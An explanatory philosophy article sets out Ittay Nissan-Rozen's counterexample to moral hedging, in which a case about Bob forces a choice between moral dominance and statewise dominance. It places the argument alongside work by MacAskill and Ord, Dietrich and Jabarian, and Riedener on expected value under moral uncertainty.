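# Ittay Nissan-Rozen's argument against moral hedging

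## What is moral hedging, and who is Ittay Nissan-Rozen?

Moral hedging is a way to decide what to do without knowing which moral theory is true. Someone who hedges considers both how likely each theory seems and how much is at stake if it is true. A small chance of doing something terrible can then outweigh a large chance of doing something slightly better. Several philosophers hold that a rational person who wants to act morally must choose in this way. Ittay Nissan-Rozen, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, presents a counterexample to this view in *Against Moral Hedging* (2015). He attributes the view's failure to the assumption that comparisons of value between moral theories are meaningful.

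### Two kinds of uncertainty

A doctor can be unsure what to do in two ways. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a doctor, Susan, whose patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. One drug cures the first condition but kills anyone who has the second. Another drug does the reverse, and a third almost cures either. Susan should give the third drug, although she is certain that one of the others would do better. Her uncertainty is descriptive because it concerns a non-moral fact, and a good enough test would remove it.

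In a variation of the case, Susan has one vial and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives at a welfare level of 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets it, she survives at 100 and Anne dies. If Susan splits it, both live at 49. Susan knows all this, but she doesn't know whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's or not at all. She has a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of one half in each view. No medical test could help her answer that question. This is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory or judgement is true.

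Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views. It achieves 49 out of a possible 50 if only Anne counts, and 98 out of a possible 100 if both count. MacAskill and Ord think Susan should split it anyway, because either alternative risks a grave wrong.

### The strong form and the weak form

In its strong form, moral hedging is a rule for maximizing. Take the value that each theory gives an option, multiply it by one's credence in the theory, and add up the products:

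EC(A) = C(T₁) × V₁(A) + C(T₂) × V₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × Vₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is one's credence in the first theory and V₁(A) is the value of option A on that theory. MacAskill and Ord call the total "expected choiceworthiness", where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Nissan-Rozen calls it "expected moral value". Susan's totals are 50 for treating Anne, 50 for treating Charlotte and 73.5 for splitting the vial.

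Andrew Sepielli, another defender of hedging, has used eating meat as an illustration, and Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril (2024), in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, work through a version with numbers. Suppose that eating meat has a value of 10 if it is permissible and −100 if it is not, and that the two possibilities seem equally likely. The expected value of eating meat is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. If abstaining has a value of 0 on both views, it has the higher expected value unless one's credence that eating meat is permissible reaches 100/110, or about 91%, so a person who is 90% sure that it is permissible should still abstain.

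The weak form also uses credence and amount of value, but does not require combining them into an expected value. A cautious hedger might give extra weight to the worse possibility. One such rule comes from Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which starts with the worst value and adds the possible improvement multiplied by some function of its probability, such as the square. At a credence of 95% that meat is permissible, the expected value of eating it is 4.5, so the strong hedger eats. The cautious rule gives −100 + 0.95² × 110, or about −0.7, so the cautious hedger abstains. Nissan-Rozen argues against both forms of hedging.

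### From Lockhart to MacAskill

Theologians debated this problem in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents were more permissive and would, for instance, allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Neither rule depends on how wrong the act would be.

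Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) revived sustained interest in the question. Lockhart began with a rule based only on probability, that one should do whatever one is most confident is permissible. He then amended it so that, where rightness comes in degrees, one should maximize expected rightness. Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, proposed a related rule that compares acts. One multiplies the probability that one act is better than another by how much better it would be in that case, and sums over the possibilities. MacAskill (2014), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Normative Uncertainty*, argued for treating uncertainty about what one ought to do just like uncertainty about the facts.

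Some philosophers reject the search for norms about how to act under moral uncertainty. In a review of Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Weatherson (2002) imagines a woman on her way to visit a sick friend when a fellow subway passenger convinces her that morality requires her to visit the neediest patient instead. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. Weatherson sees nothing to criticize in her action, and thinks that a good person cares about friends, not about doing the right thing whatever it turns out to be. If he is right, the norm Lockhart is looking for does not exist. Defenders of hedging usually reply that theirs is a norm of rationality, not of morality. Nissan-Rozen's narrower complaint concerns how one responds to moral uncertainty, not whether one should respond at all.

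### MacAskill and Ord's case for maximizing

MacAskill and Ord begin with the example of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto for dinner and would enjoy them equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case the dishes are morally equal, but she has some credence in the view that it does. Ordering the foie gras seems a mistake, because the risotto is morally better on one view and worse on neither. This reasoning relies on the principle of moral dominance. In its simplest form, the principle is that if every theory in which one has credence ranks x above y, one should prefer x to y. MacAskill and Ord use a slightly stronger version, which also applies when some of the theories rank the two equally.

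So far, this shows only that moral uncertainty matters in some way. The next step is to eliminate rival views that don't use amounts of value. One is My Favorite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most credible. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires killing one person to save ten, and 40% in a view that forbids it. Under the rule, she should kill. Then she notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and divides her 60% equally between them. The view that forbids killing is now the most credible to her, so under the rule she should not kill, even though both versions of utilitarianism still require it.

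Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule, answered that two theories count as one only if they will certainly never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and Ord reply that this divides credence among absurdly many theories. Someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 variants of the view that benefits to the worse off matter more would have to follow utilitarianism, even when the act it recommends is wrong according to all 98 variants. Gustafsson has since given up the rule for a different reason, which is that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory one takes seriously.

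The other rival is My Favorite Option, the rule of choosing the act most likely to be permissible. It handles Sophie's case well. But MacAskill and Ord give an example in which an agent has about a third of her credence in each of three theories, and the rule favours swapping A for B, B for C, and C for A′, although A′ is worse than A on all three theories. Both rules also ignore stakes. If an agent has 51% credence in a theory on which an act is very slightly better than the alternative, and 49% in a theory on which it is a grave wrong, both rules recommend the act.

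That leaves some form of hedging. MacAskill and Ord argue by analogy for hedging by expected value. We use the same decision theory for uncertainty about biology, history and tomorrow's weather, so they think it would be arbitrary to switch when the uncertainty is moral. The analogy can hold even if moral truths are necessary truths, which have no chances. The thousandth digit of π is also necessary, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7.

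Another case makes the opponent's position harder to defend. Someone deciding whether to eat chicken is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt call for different decision rules, she might have good reason to devote a lot of resources to finding out which kind she has before she decides, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre.

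The conclusion is more modest than the title suggests. They insist that moral and descriptive uncertainty be treated the same way, so if Buchak's theory is right for descriptive uncertainty, they are happy to use it for moral uncertainty as well. They give a similar answer to the objection that a tiny credence in an absolutist theory, on which lying is infinitely wrong, would outweigh everything else. Tiny chances of infinite value cause the same problem in ordinary decision theory, they reply, and whatever solves it there will solve it here.

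They also use rough arithmetic to answer the charge that hedging demands too much of people. Suppose giving $3,400 does as much good as saving a child's life, and suppose that if Peter Singer is right about our duties to the poor, the reason to give is at least ten times as strong as the reason to keep the money would be if he is wrong. Then a 10% credence in Singer's view is enough to make giving the appropriate choice. At less than 1%, keeping the money may be appropriate. The choice therefore depends on how much doubt is warranted, and finding that out takes some moral philosophy.

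The argument also requires each theory to give meaning to the size of the differences between options, and those sizes to be comparable across theories. MacAskill and Ord think this condition is sometimes clearly met. For example, utilitarianism and a theory exactly like it except that Richard Nixon's welfare counts for nothing plainly assign the same value to everyone else's welfare. Where no comparison is available, they say, their rule does not apply. Their article appeared three years after Nissan-Rozen's and does not discuss it. For simplicity, it also leaves out cases that combine moral and descriptive uncertainty, such as his counterexample.

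### Risk, and the units of value

Moral theories can disagree about risk as well as about what matters. Take a choice between one certain death and a 1% chance of 100 deaths. The expected number of deaths is one either way. A risk-neutral theory values a gamble at its expected value, so if it counts every death equally, it ranks the two options equally. A risk-averse theory ranks the certain death as better because that option rules out 100 deaths. A risk-seeking theory ranks the gamble as better because it gives a 99% chance that nobody dies.

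Von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, turns a ranking of gambles into numbers, provided the ranking meets certain consistency conditions. Suppose 100 deaths have a utility of 0 and no deaths a utility of 1. The utility of one death is then the probability of no deaths in whichever gamble between those two extremes the theory ranks equal to one death. A risk-neutral theory ranks one death equal to a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 100, so one death has a utility of 0.99. A risk-averse theory might instead rank it equal to a gamble with a 99.5% chance of no deaths, which gives it a utility of 0.995. The gamble with a 1% chance of 100 deaths still has a utility of 0.99, which is lower because this theory prefers the certain death. The utilities now include the theory's risk aversion, and each gamble is worth exactly its expected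 utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was a convenience. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are warmer. This freedom is harmless within a single theory, but it causes trouble when a hedger combines theories. In the meat example, suppose we divide all the values on the theory that condemns meat by 20. Eating meat now scores −5 on that theory instead of −100, abstaining still scores 0, and the theory ranks every gamble as before. But the expected value of eating meat rises from −45 to 2.5, so the hedger should now eat it. VNM utilities alone are therefore not enough to determine how to hedge, and something else has to fix how units of utility compare between the theories.

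Another principle, from ordinary decision theory, is statewise dominance, which Nissan-Rozen calls Standard Dominance. If one would prefer x to y whichever descriptive state turned out to be actual, one should prefer x. Suppose a doctor would prefer drug x to drug y if the patient has the first condition, and also if the patient has the second. Then she should prefer x without waiting for the test. Standard Dominance resembles moral dominance, with states of the world in place of moral theories.

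### Nissan-Rozen's other work

Nissan-Rozen earned his doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics and spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow in Jerusalem before joining the philosophy department there. The Hebrew University's *Prof. Ittay Nissan-Rozen* page lists him as a professor and head of the university's philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) programme.

Much of his research listed in the directory PhilPeople concerns chance and risk. A 2019 article explains why lotteries can be fair, and a 2020 paper divides the value of a risky prospect into an instrumental part and an intrinsic part. In *How to Be an Ex-Post Egalitarian and an Ex-Ante Paretian* (2017), he argued that rationality does not require dominance when distributing goods among people. *Is Value under Hypothesis Value?* (2018) examines hedgers' unstated assumption that, on the hypothesis that an option's value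 is x, a rational person should value it at x.

Nissan-Rozen thinks moral beliefs come in degrees. In *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* (2017), he argued that nobody can make good sense of how people reason about which acts are better than others without accepting this. He calls the view that these degrees behave like probabilities "moral Bayesianism", and he and two colleagues, Haim Cohen and Anat Maril, later tested whether it is true of actual people.

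The test uses a basic rule of probability, that if exactly one of two things must happen, a person's confidence in the first and in the second should add up to 100%. Desires need not follow this rule, since a person can badly want both coffee and tea. In the main study, 355 people recruited online in Israel moved a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to show how strongly they believed, desired or morally approved of something. Each person saw only one half of each dilemma, for instance either letting refugees into the country or sending them back. Cohen and colleagues then added the average answers for the two halves and measured how far the sum fell from 100. The mean gap was 7.04 points for beliefs, 10.75 for moral judgements and 16.62 for desires. The gap for moral judgements was statistically significantly different from the gap for desires, but not from the gap for beliefs.

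An earlier study of 389 people found the same contrast between beliefs and desires, whether the dilemmas were important or trivial. A third study, with 717 people and 21 moral dilemmas, found that desires came closer to adding up when the subject was moral, as one would expect if people tend to want what they think is right.

The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. In the main study, the three groups answered questions about different dilemmas, which may account for part of the difference between them. The sums were calculated from group averages, which can add up correctly even when individuals' answers don't, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A statistical model that treats moral judgements like beliefs predicted the data about 9.6 times better than one that treats them like desires, but a direct test of whether moral judgements match beliefs was inconclusive.

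Even a perfect experimental result would support only part of the case for moral hedging. Cohen and colleagues distinguish certitude, which is how sure someone is that an act is wrong, from importance, which is how wrong the act would be. Most people are as sure that lying to a friend for gain is wrong as they are that murder is, but they don't think the two are equally bad. The experiments measured certitude. Someone can accept that certitude comes in degrees, as Nissan-Rozen does, and still deny that a rational person must multiply it by importance and add up the results across moral theories.

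## How does his counterexample work?

Nissan-Rozen's counterexample combines the two kinds of uncertainty that the doctor Susan faced separately. Bob doesn't know which of two moral theories is true or what one of his acts will bring about. Both theories rank the other act higher. Yet if he hedges, he will prefer the uncertain act once he learns the facts, whatever they turn out to be. Nissan-Rozen published the case in *Economics and Philosophy* and directs it against a family of decision rules as well as maximizing expected moral value.

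### A dilemma about risk

The case requires a moral theory whose attitude to risk differs from Bob's. A defender of hedging might object that a rational person can't believe such a theory, so Nissan-Rozen responds with a dilemma. If rational people may believe only theories that share their attitude to risk, hedging is empty or meaningless. If they may believe other theories too, hedging can violate statewise dominance.

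One way to satisfy the restriction that Bob and his theories agree about risk is to measure value on every theory in VNM utilities. Every theory then counts as risk-neutral about value by definition. But VNM utilities alone don't determine how a unit on one theory compares with a unit on another, so an instruction to weigh the two against each other has no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry, that amounts of choiceworthiness may be only a convenient way to represent a theory's ranking of risky prospects.

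The alternative is to treat value as a quantity in its own right, such as total welfare, and to forbid credence in any theory whose risk attitude differs from the agent's own. Hedging is then meaningful but applies to very few people, because giving even 1% credence to a theory with a more cautious risk attitude would by itself make someone irrational.

The ban is also hard to justify. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) say that a person can be morally uncertain about the correct degree of risk aversion, as well as the correct rate for discounting the future and the correct priority for the worse off. Whether value must behave like VNM utility is an old dispute. The economist John Harsanyi held that the kind of utility that matters in ethics does behave this way, and Amartya Sen denied it. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen but add that the answer shouldn't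 matter here. Even if Harsanyi were right, a person might not know it, and a norm for people who are unsure about morality has to start from what they believe.

A theory that is cautious about value is not incoherent either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a utilitarian can measure an outcome's goodness by its total welfare and still follow expected utility theory without giving twice the utility to twice the welfare. Utility could be any increasing function of welfare, including one that flattens out as welfare rises and so makes the theory risk-averse. It would be odd to forbid Bob from having any credence in such a view. That leaves the second half of the dilemma, where Bob's case is relevant.

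### Bob's case

Bob divides his credence equally between two theories, T₁ and T₂. There are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. T₁ assigns them values of 1, 0 and 0.3 respectively, and T₂ assigns them 0, 1 and 0.6. T₂ is risk-neutral. T₁ is risk-averse, and values an act that has a chance p of leading to A and otherwise leads to B at p². T₁ therefore values an even chance of A or B at 0.25, whereas a risk-neutral theory with the same values for the outcomes would value it at 0.5.

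A story may make the letters easier to follow, though only the numbers are Nissan-Rozen's. Suppose Bob has to decide how to spend a bequest. Outcome A is the full restoration of a concert hall, B is the full restoration of a wetland, and C is a modest repair of each. Only culture matters on T₁, and only nature matters on T₂. Bob can either pay for the two modest repairs himself (act c) or give the money to a foundation (act l). The foundation has already chosen either the hall or the wetland, and as far as Bob knows, the two are equally likely.

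| Act | If the foundation chose the hall | If the foundation chose the wetland | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | C, worth 0.45 | C, worth 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| l | A, worth 0.5 | B, worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

T₁ ranks c above l, by 0.3 to 0.25, and so does T₂, by 0.6 to 0.5. Moral dominance therefore requires Bob to prefer c. Expected moral value also favors c, by 0.45 to 0.375.

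Suppose Bob finds out that the foundation chose the hall. Act l then leads to A, which is worth 1 on T₁ and 0 on T₂. Since he has half his credence in each theory, A is worth 0.5 to him as a hedger. Act c leads to C, which is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, so he should prefer l. If he finds out instead that the foundation chose the wetland, l leads to B, which is also worth 0.5, so he should again prefer l. Statewise dominance therefore requires him to prefer l before he finds out which one the foundation chose.

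Bob can't satisfy both principles. If he maximizes expected moral value, he picks c, an act he would reject if he knew the facts, whatever they were. If he picks l, he goes against every moral theory he believes.

The conflict comes from the order in which Bob combines the numbers. If T₁ were risk-neutral, l would be worth 0.5 on T₁, and its expected moral value would be 0.5. Bob also gets 0.5 when he works out what l is worth in each state and then averages over the states. When every theory is risk-neutral, averaging first over states gives the same result as averaging first over theories. (Dietrich and Jabarian build distinct versions of the expected-value rule from these two orders.) But l is worth 0.25 less on T₁ because of the risk. Bob has half his credence in T₁, so this lowers l's expected moral value by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.375.

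On T₁, l is a gamble between the best outcome and the worst one. But when Bob averages over the theories, the value is 0.5 either way, because any loss on T₁ is offset by an equal gain on T₂. So T₁ assigns l a lower value because of a risk that, by Bob's own way of counting, he isn't taking.

### Bob's reasons for preferring l

Nissan-Rozen thinks that a hedger in Bob's position has good reason to favour l, on two grounds. One is that Bob himself is risk-neutral about moral value, and applying that attitude to the values of the outcomes favours l, by 0.5 to 0.45. Bob ends up with c only by adopting the caution of a theory that he thinks is as likely to be false as true.

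This ground is open to challenge because T₁ includes more than values for A, B and C. It also includes the claim that gambling with those values is morally worse than a risk-neutral person would think. If Bob sets that claim aside and applies his own risk attitude to T₁'s values, he is hedging between T₂ and a risk-neutral version of T₁ rather than T₁ itself, and he may have no credence in that version. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether risk attitudes belong to morality or to the person choosing. Dietrich and Jabarian's examples suggest that they can belong to morality.

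The other ground, consistency over time, is harder to dismiss. Suppose the foundation will announce its choice tomorrow. Bob can predict today that, whatever he hears, he will wish he had given it the money. Say he commits to the modest repairs anyway, and tomorrow his solicitor offers to redirect the bequest to the foundation for a fee that lowers the value of the result by 0.02 on both theories. He will accept, since 0.48 is more than 0.45. He then has what l would have given him, minus the fee. On both theories, he would have done better to choose l at the start, and he could have foreseen this.

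He also has a motive to avoid the news. If he waits for the announcement, he will choose l, which he values today at only 0.375. If he decides now, he will get c, which he values at 0.45. So he would give something up to decide before he knows the facts, even if waiting itself did him no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both giving something up to avoid information and making sequences of choices that are certainly worse than an available alternative among the known failings of people who depart from expected utility theory.

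T₁ is the only risk-averse theory, but someone certain of it would not change her mind as Bob does. If the foundation had chosen the hall, she would wish she had picked l, and if it had chosen the wetland, she would be glad she had picked c. Someone certain of T₂ would have the reverse reactions. Only Bob, who averages the two theories again after the news, ends up preferring l in both cases. He could avoid the loss by resolving today to stick with c and ignoring his preferences tomorrow, but he would then be acting against what hedging recommends to him at the time.

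### Three ways out

To escape the conflict, a hedger has to give something up. She could abandon statewise dominance and accept that Bob should choose c. This is awkward for anyone who defends hedging by analogy with ordinary decision theory, as MacAskill and Ord do. The sure-thing principle is a standard axiom of expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if one ought to choose an act supposing that some event one can't influence occurs, and also supposing that it doesn't, one ought to choose the act. Some theories reject this axiom, including Buchak's, which MacAskill and Ord are willing to fall back on. But even Buchak's theory satisfies dominance when each state determines the exact outcome of every act, as it does in Bob's case. The analogy therefore does little to help a hedger explain why dominance should fail here.

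She could instead abandon moral dominance and accept that Bob should choose l. Bob would then be doing something he knows is wrong according to both T₁ and T₂. Moral dominance is also the first step in MacAskill and Ord's case for hedging, where it explains why Jane should order the risotto. A hedger who gives it up in general needs some other reason to think that moral uncertainty should affect our choices at all.

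Or she could deny that value on T₁ and value on T₂ are comparable, which is the response Nissan-Rozen prefers. Moral dominance doesn't require comparing them, because c ranks above l on each theory's own scale. But the argument for l does, because Bob's totals of 0.5 and 0.45 come from adding a number on one scale to a number on the other, as if the units were the same size.

An added calculation shows how much the conflict depends on the exchange rate between T₁ and T₂. Multiplying all of T₂'s values by 2 doesn't change how T₂ ranks acts or gambles. But c is then worth 0.75 in both states, while l is worth 0.5 if the foundation chose the hall and 1 if it chose the wetland. Neither act is better in both states, so statewise dominance no longer favours l. It favours l only if a unit on T₂ is worth between 0.75 and about 1.17 units on T₁. If no fact determines the exchange rate, no fact makes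 l better for Bob in either state, so the conflict disappears and he can keep both dominance principles and choose c.

This diagnosis is attractive because it lets us keep both principles. But it undermines hedging, since both the strong and weak forms need amounts that are unavailable without comparisons. Bob would need a rule that doesn't rely on comparisons, such as the one Nissan-Rozen proposed in 2012.

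However, the counterexample shows only that several assumptions can't all be true together, not that the diagnosis is correct. Someone who is more confident of intertheoretic comparisons than of one of the dominance principles can reject that principle instead. MacAskill and Ord's pair of utilitarian theories, which differ only over Richard Nixon's welfare, might give someone that confidence. Nissan-Rozen needs independent grounds for doubting intertheoretic comparisons, or for thinking that both dominance principles are more secure than they are.

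### Hedging only when the facts are certain

A defender might limit hedging to choices in which the only uncertainty is moral. Susan knew exactly what would happen to Anne and Charlotte if she split the vial, but Bob doesn't know what the foundation chose, so the rule wouldn't cover his case. MacAskill and Ord set such cases aside, but they don't suggest limiting hedging in this way.

Nissan-Rozen rejects this retreat, and it fails in Bob's case because the steps that favour l use hedging only where the facts are settled. Bob compares A with C supposing that the foundation chose the hall, and B with C supposing that it chose the wetland. The restricted rule applies to both comparisons and favours l in each. Statewise dominance then requires Bob to prefer l under uncertainty, while moral dominance still requires c. The restricted hedger therefore still has to give up one of the two principles.

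Restricting hedging to people with no doubts about the facts would also mean that it almost never applied. Someone who wonders whether to eat chicken is usually unsure what chickens experience, and whether buying one chicken meal affects how many chickens farmers raise. A doctor who is unsure about the moral status of a fetus is also unsure how a treatment will turn out.

### Which hedgers does the case catch?

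The calculations from here on are additions to Nissan-Rozen's case and are not his own. They test how far it reaches.

Bob's predicament depends on what else he can do. Suppose he could also pay for the concert hall himself (act a) or for the wetland himself (act b). Each has an expected moral value of 0.5, compared with 0.45 for c and 0.375 for l, so a hedger would choose a or b. That choice breaks neither principle, because no option is better than a or b in both states, and no option ranks above either of them on both theories. The conflict is only over how Bob ranks c against l, so it affects his choice only when a and b are unavailable, and a hedger who has those options may not notice it. This doesn't rescue the strong form, because a theory of rational preference should cover any pair of options, and it is easy to imagine a will that rules out a and b.

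The other limit is more serious, because Nissan-Rozen claims to refute the weak form of hedging as well as the strong one. Suppose Bob is a cautious hedger who takes the square root of each moral value before averaging over the theories. The values 0 and 1 stay the same, so A and B are still worth 0.5 each. But 0.3 becomes about 0.55 and 0.6 becomes about 0.77, so C is worth about 0.66. Now c is better whichever project the foundation chose, so statewise dominance and moral dominance both favour c and do not conflict. Much milder caution, such as raising each value to the power of 0.85, still puts c slightly ahead.

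The risk-weighted rule from the meat example also avoids this problem. In each state, l is worth 0 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 and c is worth 0.3 + 0.5² × 0.3 = 0.375.

So Bob's numbers don't put every hedger in conflict with both theories, but slightly different numbers create that conflict for the others. If we reduce the value of C to 0.2 on T₁ and 0.45 on T₂ and change nothing else, both theories now rank l above c, by 0.25 to 0.2 and by 0.5 to 0.45. The square-root hedger still prefers c in each state, by about 0.56 to 0.5, and so does the risk-weighted hedger, by 0.2625 to 0.25. This time the risk-neutral hedger avoids the conflict, since he values c at only 0.325 and agrees with both theories that l is better.

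| Value of C on T₁ and T₂ | Both theories rank higher | Risk-neutral hedger prefers in each state | Square-root hedger prefers in each state | Risk-weighted hedger prefers in each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 (Nissan-Rozen's numbers) | c | l (conflict) | c | c |
| 0.2 and 0.45 (altered numbers) | l | l | c (conflict) | c (conflict) |

Many rules count as weak forms of hedging, and a counterexample to one doesn't refute the others. Refuting the weak form therefore takes either a separate case for each rule or a general proof. The altered numbers suggest that such cases are not hard to find. One can look for a theory whose risk attitude differs from the hedger's, then adjust C until the two principles conflict. Two successes don't prove that this always works, and it can't work against a square-root hedger whose theories all share his square-root attitude to risk. The order of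 averaging makes no difference for him, just as it makes none for a risk-neutral hedger with only risk-neutral theories. Against those hedgers, Nissan-Rozen has to rely on the other half of his dilemma and persuade them that a rational person may believe a theory that is more or less cautious than she is.

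## Which dominance principle should give way?

"Maximize expected value" has more than one meaning for someone who is unsure about both the facts and morality. Dietrich and Jabarian (2019) define four main versions in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*. Bob prefers c under some versions and l under at least one, so a hedger who picks a version may also be choosing between moral dominance and statewise dominance.

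Their basic unit is a world, an outcome paired with a moral theory. Once someone knows which world is actual, no uncertainty remains. If Bob chooses l, four worlds are equally likely, shown here with what c would have given him instead.

| | T₁ is true | T₂ is true |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation chose the hall | l: 1, c: 0.3 | l: 0, c: 0.6 |
| The foundation chose the wetland | l: 0, c: 0.3 | l: 1, c: 0.6 |

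Neither act is better in all four cells. Moral dominance compares the acts column by column, and c is better in both columns once l's value under T₁ is reduced for risk. But l is better in both rows, which are what statewise dominance compares, with an average of 0.5 against c's 0.45.

### Four versions of expected value

The standard version, which MacAskill and Ord defend, takes the value each theory assigns to the option, including its risk, and averages those values. The ex post version takes the value of the outcome in each world and averages over the worlds, so the theories' attitudes to risk have no effect.

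The ex ante version pools both kinds of uncertainty into one gamble over amounts of value, calculates what that gamble is worth according to each theory, and averages the results. This means applying each theory to a gamble that is partly about whether that theory is true. Dietrich and Jabarian acknowledge that this is peculiar, but they intend it. The reverse version treats the outcome as known and the theory as unknown, values the resulting gamble according to each theory, and averages over theories and outcomes.

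Dietrich and Jabarian illustrate the differences with two equally credible theories. Both are risk-averse and value an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1. One option is sure to lead to an outcome worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. Another option is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both theories and one worth 0 on both. The last two columns apply the same versions to Bob, which Dietrich and Jabarian do not do.

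| Version | Certain outcome, theories disagree | Coin toss, theories agree | Bob's c | Bob's l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Ex post | 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Ex ante | 1 | 1 | 0.41 or 0.44 | 0.375 |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 | 0.41 or 0.44 | 0.375 |

The standard version penalizes only descriptive risk, the reverse version only moral risk, the ex ante version both, and the ex post version neither. There are many more versions, one for each way of dividing up what a person might learn before evaluating an option. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the versions agree if and only if every theory the person gives credence to values gambles at the expected value of their outcomes. Bob gives half his credence to a theory that does not, so the versions do not all agree for him.

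Two of the entries for c give two values because Nissan-Rozen's description of T₁ covers only gambles between A and B. The ex ante and reverse versions also depend on the value T₁ assigns to an even chance of 0.3 or 0.6. T₁ might follow Buchak's risk-weighted rule, which gives 0.3 + 0.5² × 0.3 = 0.375, or it might average the square roots of the two values and square the result, which gives about 0.437. Both methods value a chance p of A at p², so both fit the description.

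On either reading, the ex ante and reverse versions favour c both before and after Bob hears the news, so his case isn't a problem for them. But a small change to the case makes them violate moral dominance. If C is worth 0.251 on T₁ and 0.501 on T₂, both theories still rank c above l, but these versions value c at only about 0.34 or 0.37, which is less than l's 0.375. The standard version never violates moral dominance, because it averages the values that the theories themselves give the options. The ex post version never violates statewise dominance, because it averages over states the values that Bob would give the outcomes if he knew the facts.

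Dietrich and Jabarian don't recommend a version. They suggest that, without a convincing argument to do otherwise, it is natural to take the same attitude to moral risk that one thinks correct for risk in general. But they expect the choice to be as hard as the old one between giving people equal prospects and equal outcomes. In the 2019 paper, they mention Nissan-Rozen only in a footnote, as one of several authors who disagree about whether value must behave like VNM utility. They list his paper in the references of their later article, which appeared in the same journal as his.

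### Bob's case on a VNM scale

A hedger might try to avoid the choice by changing how T₁ measures value. T₁ ranks C, worth 0.3, equal to a gamble with a √0.3 (about 55%) chance of A and B otherwise. On a VNM scale with A at 1 and B at 0, C is therefore worth about 0.55 and l 0.5. T₂ is risk-neutral, so its values stay the same.

The expected value of c is now about 0.57, and that of l is 0.5. Since A and B are still worth 0.5 each to Bob, c is also better than l in both states, and the conflict disappears. No exchange rate between the theories would restore it, because C is now better than the average of A and B on each theory's scale. For l to be better in both states, a unit on T₂ would have to be worth both less than about 0.75 units on T₁, for the state in which the foundation chose the hall, and more than about 1.37, for the state in which it chose the wetland.

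Nissan-Rozen answers that units of this kind have no moral meaning. A risk-neutral theory could assign the same values as T₁, with A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.3. The two theories would then assign the same amount of good to the modest repairs and differ only in how they treat risk. But on VNM scales, the repairs get 0.55 under T₁ and 0.3 under the risk-neutral theory, so a difference about risk looks like a difference about the value of the repairs. A hedger who averages these numbers is therefore not weighing how much good each theory assigns to the outcomes.

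This answer requires some measure of moral value that doesn't come from gambles. If T₁ is a theory about welfare, total welfare might provide one. For other theories, it is less clear what "0.3" means, and Stefan Riedener presses this point.

### Riedener's theorem

Suppose someone claims that saving Edward's life is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte's. Riedener (2021, *Uncertain Values*) thinks we don't understand this claim until the speaker explains it, for instance by adding that saving ten people like Edward would be exactly as good as saving 37 like Charlotte. Comparisons of amounts of value between two moral theories need an explanation even more. Riedener looks for it in judgements about which options are better given uncertainty about which theory is true. He calls this kind of goodness "m-value", short for meta-value.

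His theorem has three conditions:

- Each theory's ranking of prospects satisfies the VNM axioms. It is complete and transitive. If x is better than y, a gamble between x and z is better than the same gamble with y in place of x (Independence). And if x is better than y and y is better than z, some gamble between x and z is better than y and another is worse (Continuity).
- The ranking by m-value satisfies the same axioms.
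- The Pareto Condition holds. This is moral dominance applied to m-value, in the form that also covers options some of the theories rank equally. It adds that options ranked equally by every theory with any credence have equal m-value.

It follows that a single set of numbers, one for each pair of a theory and an outcome, reproduces all the rankings. Each theory ranks prospects by the expected value of its own numbers, and the m-value ranking uses the expected value of all the numbers, weighted by credence in each theory. Only the zero and the unit of the whole set are arbitrary. If we define amounts of moral value as these numbers, one should maximize expected value. Riedener's theorem is similar to one John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which was about people instead of moral theories.

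We can use the definition to find an exchange rate. Suppose Bob, with half his credence in each theory, judges that restoring the hall for certain and restoring the wetland for certain have equal m-value. Then the gap between A and B is equally large on T₁ and T₂. If he judged the two options equal only when his credence in T₁ was a third, the gap on T₁ would be twice the gap on T₂.

This works only if the ranking by m-value covers some odd prospects. Riedener imagines a button, built by a demon who knows the true theory, that benefits an animal if one theory is true and a person if another is. Nobody will face this choice, but it is conceivable, and he thinks a theory of m-value should apply to it.

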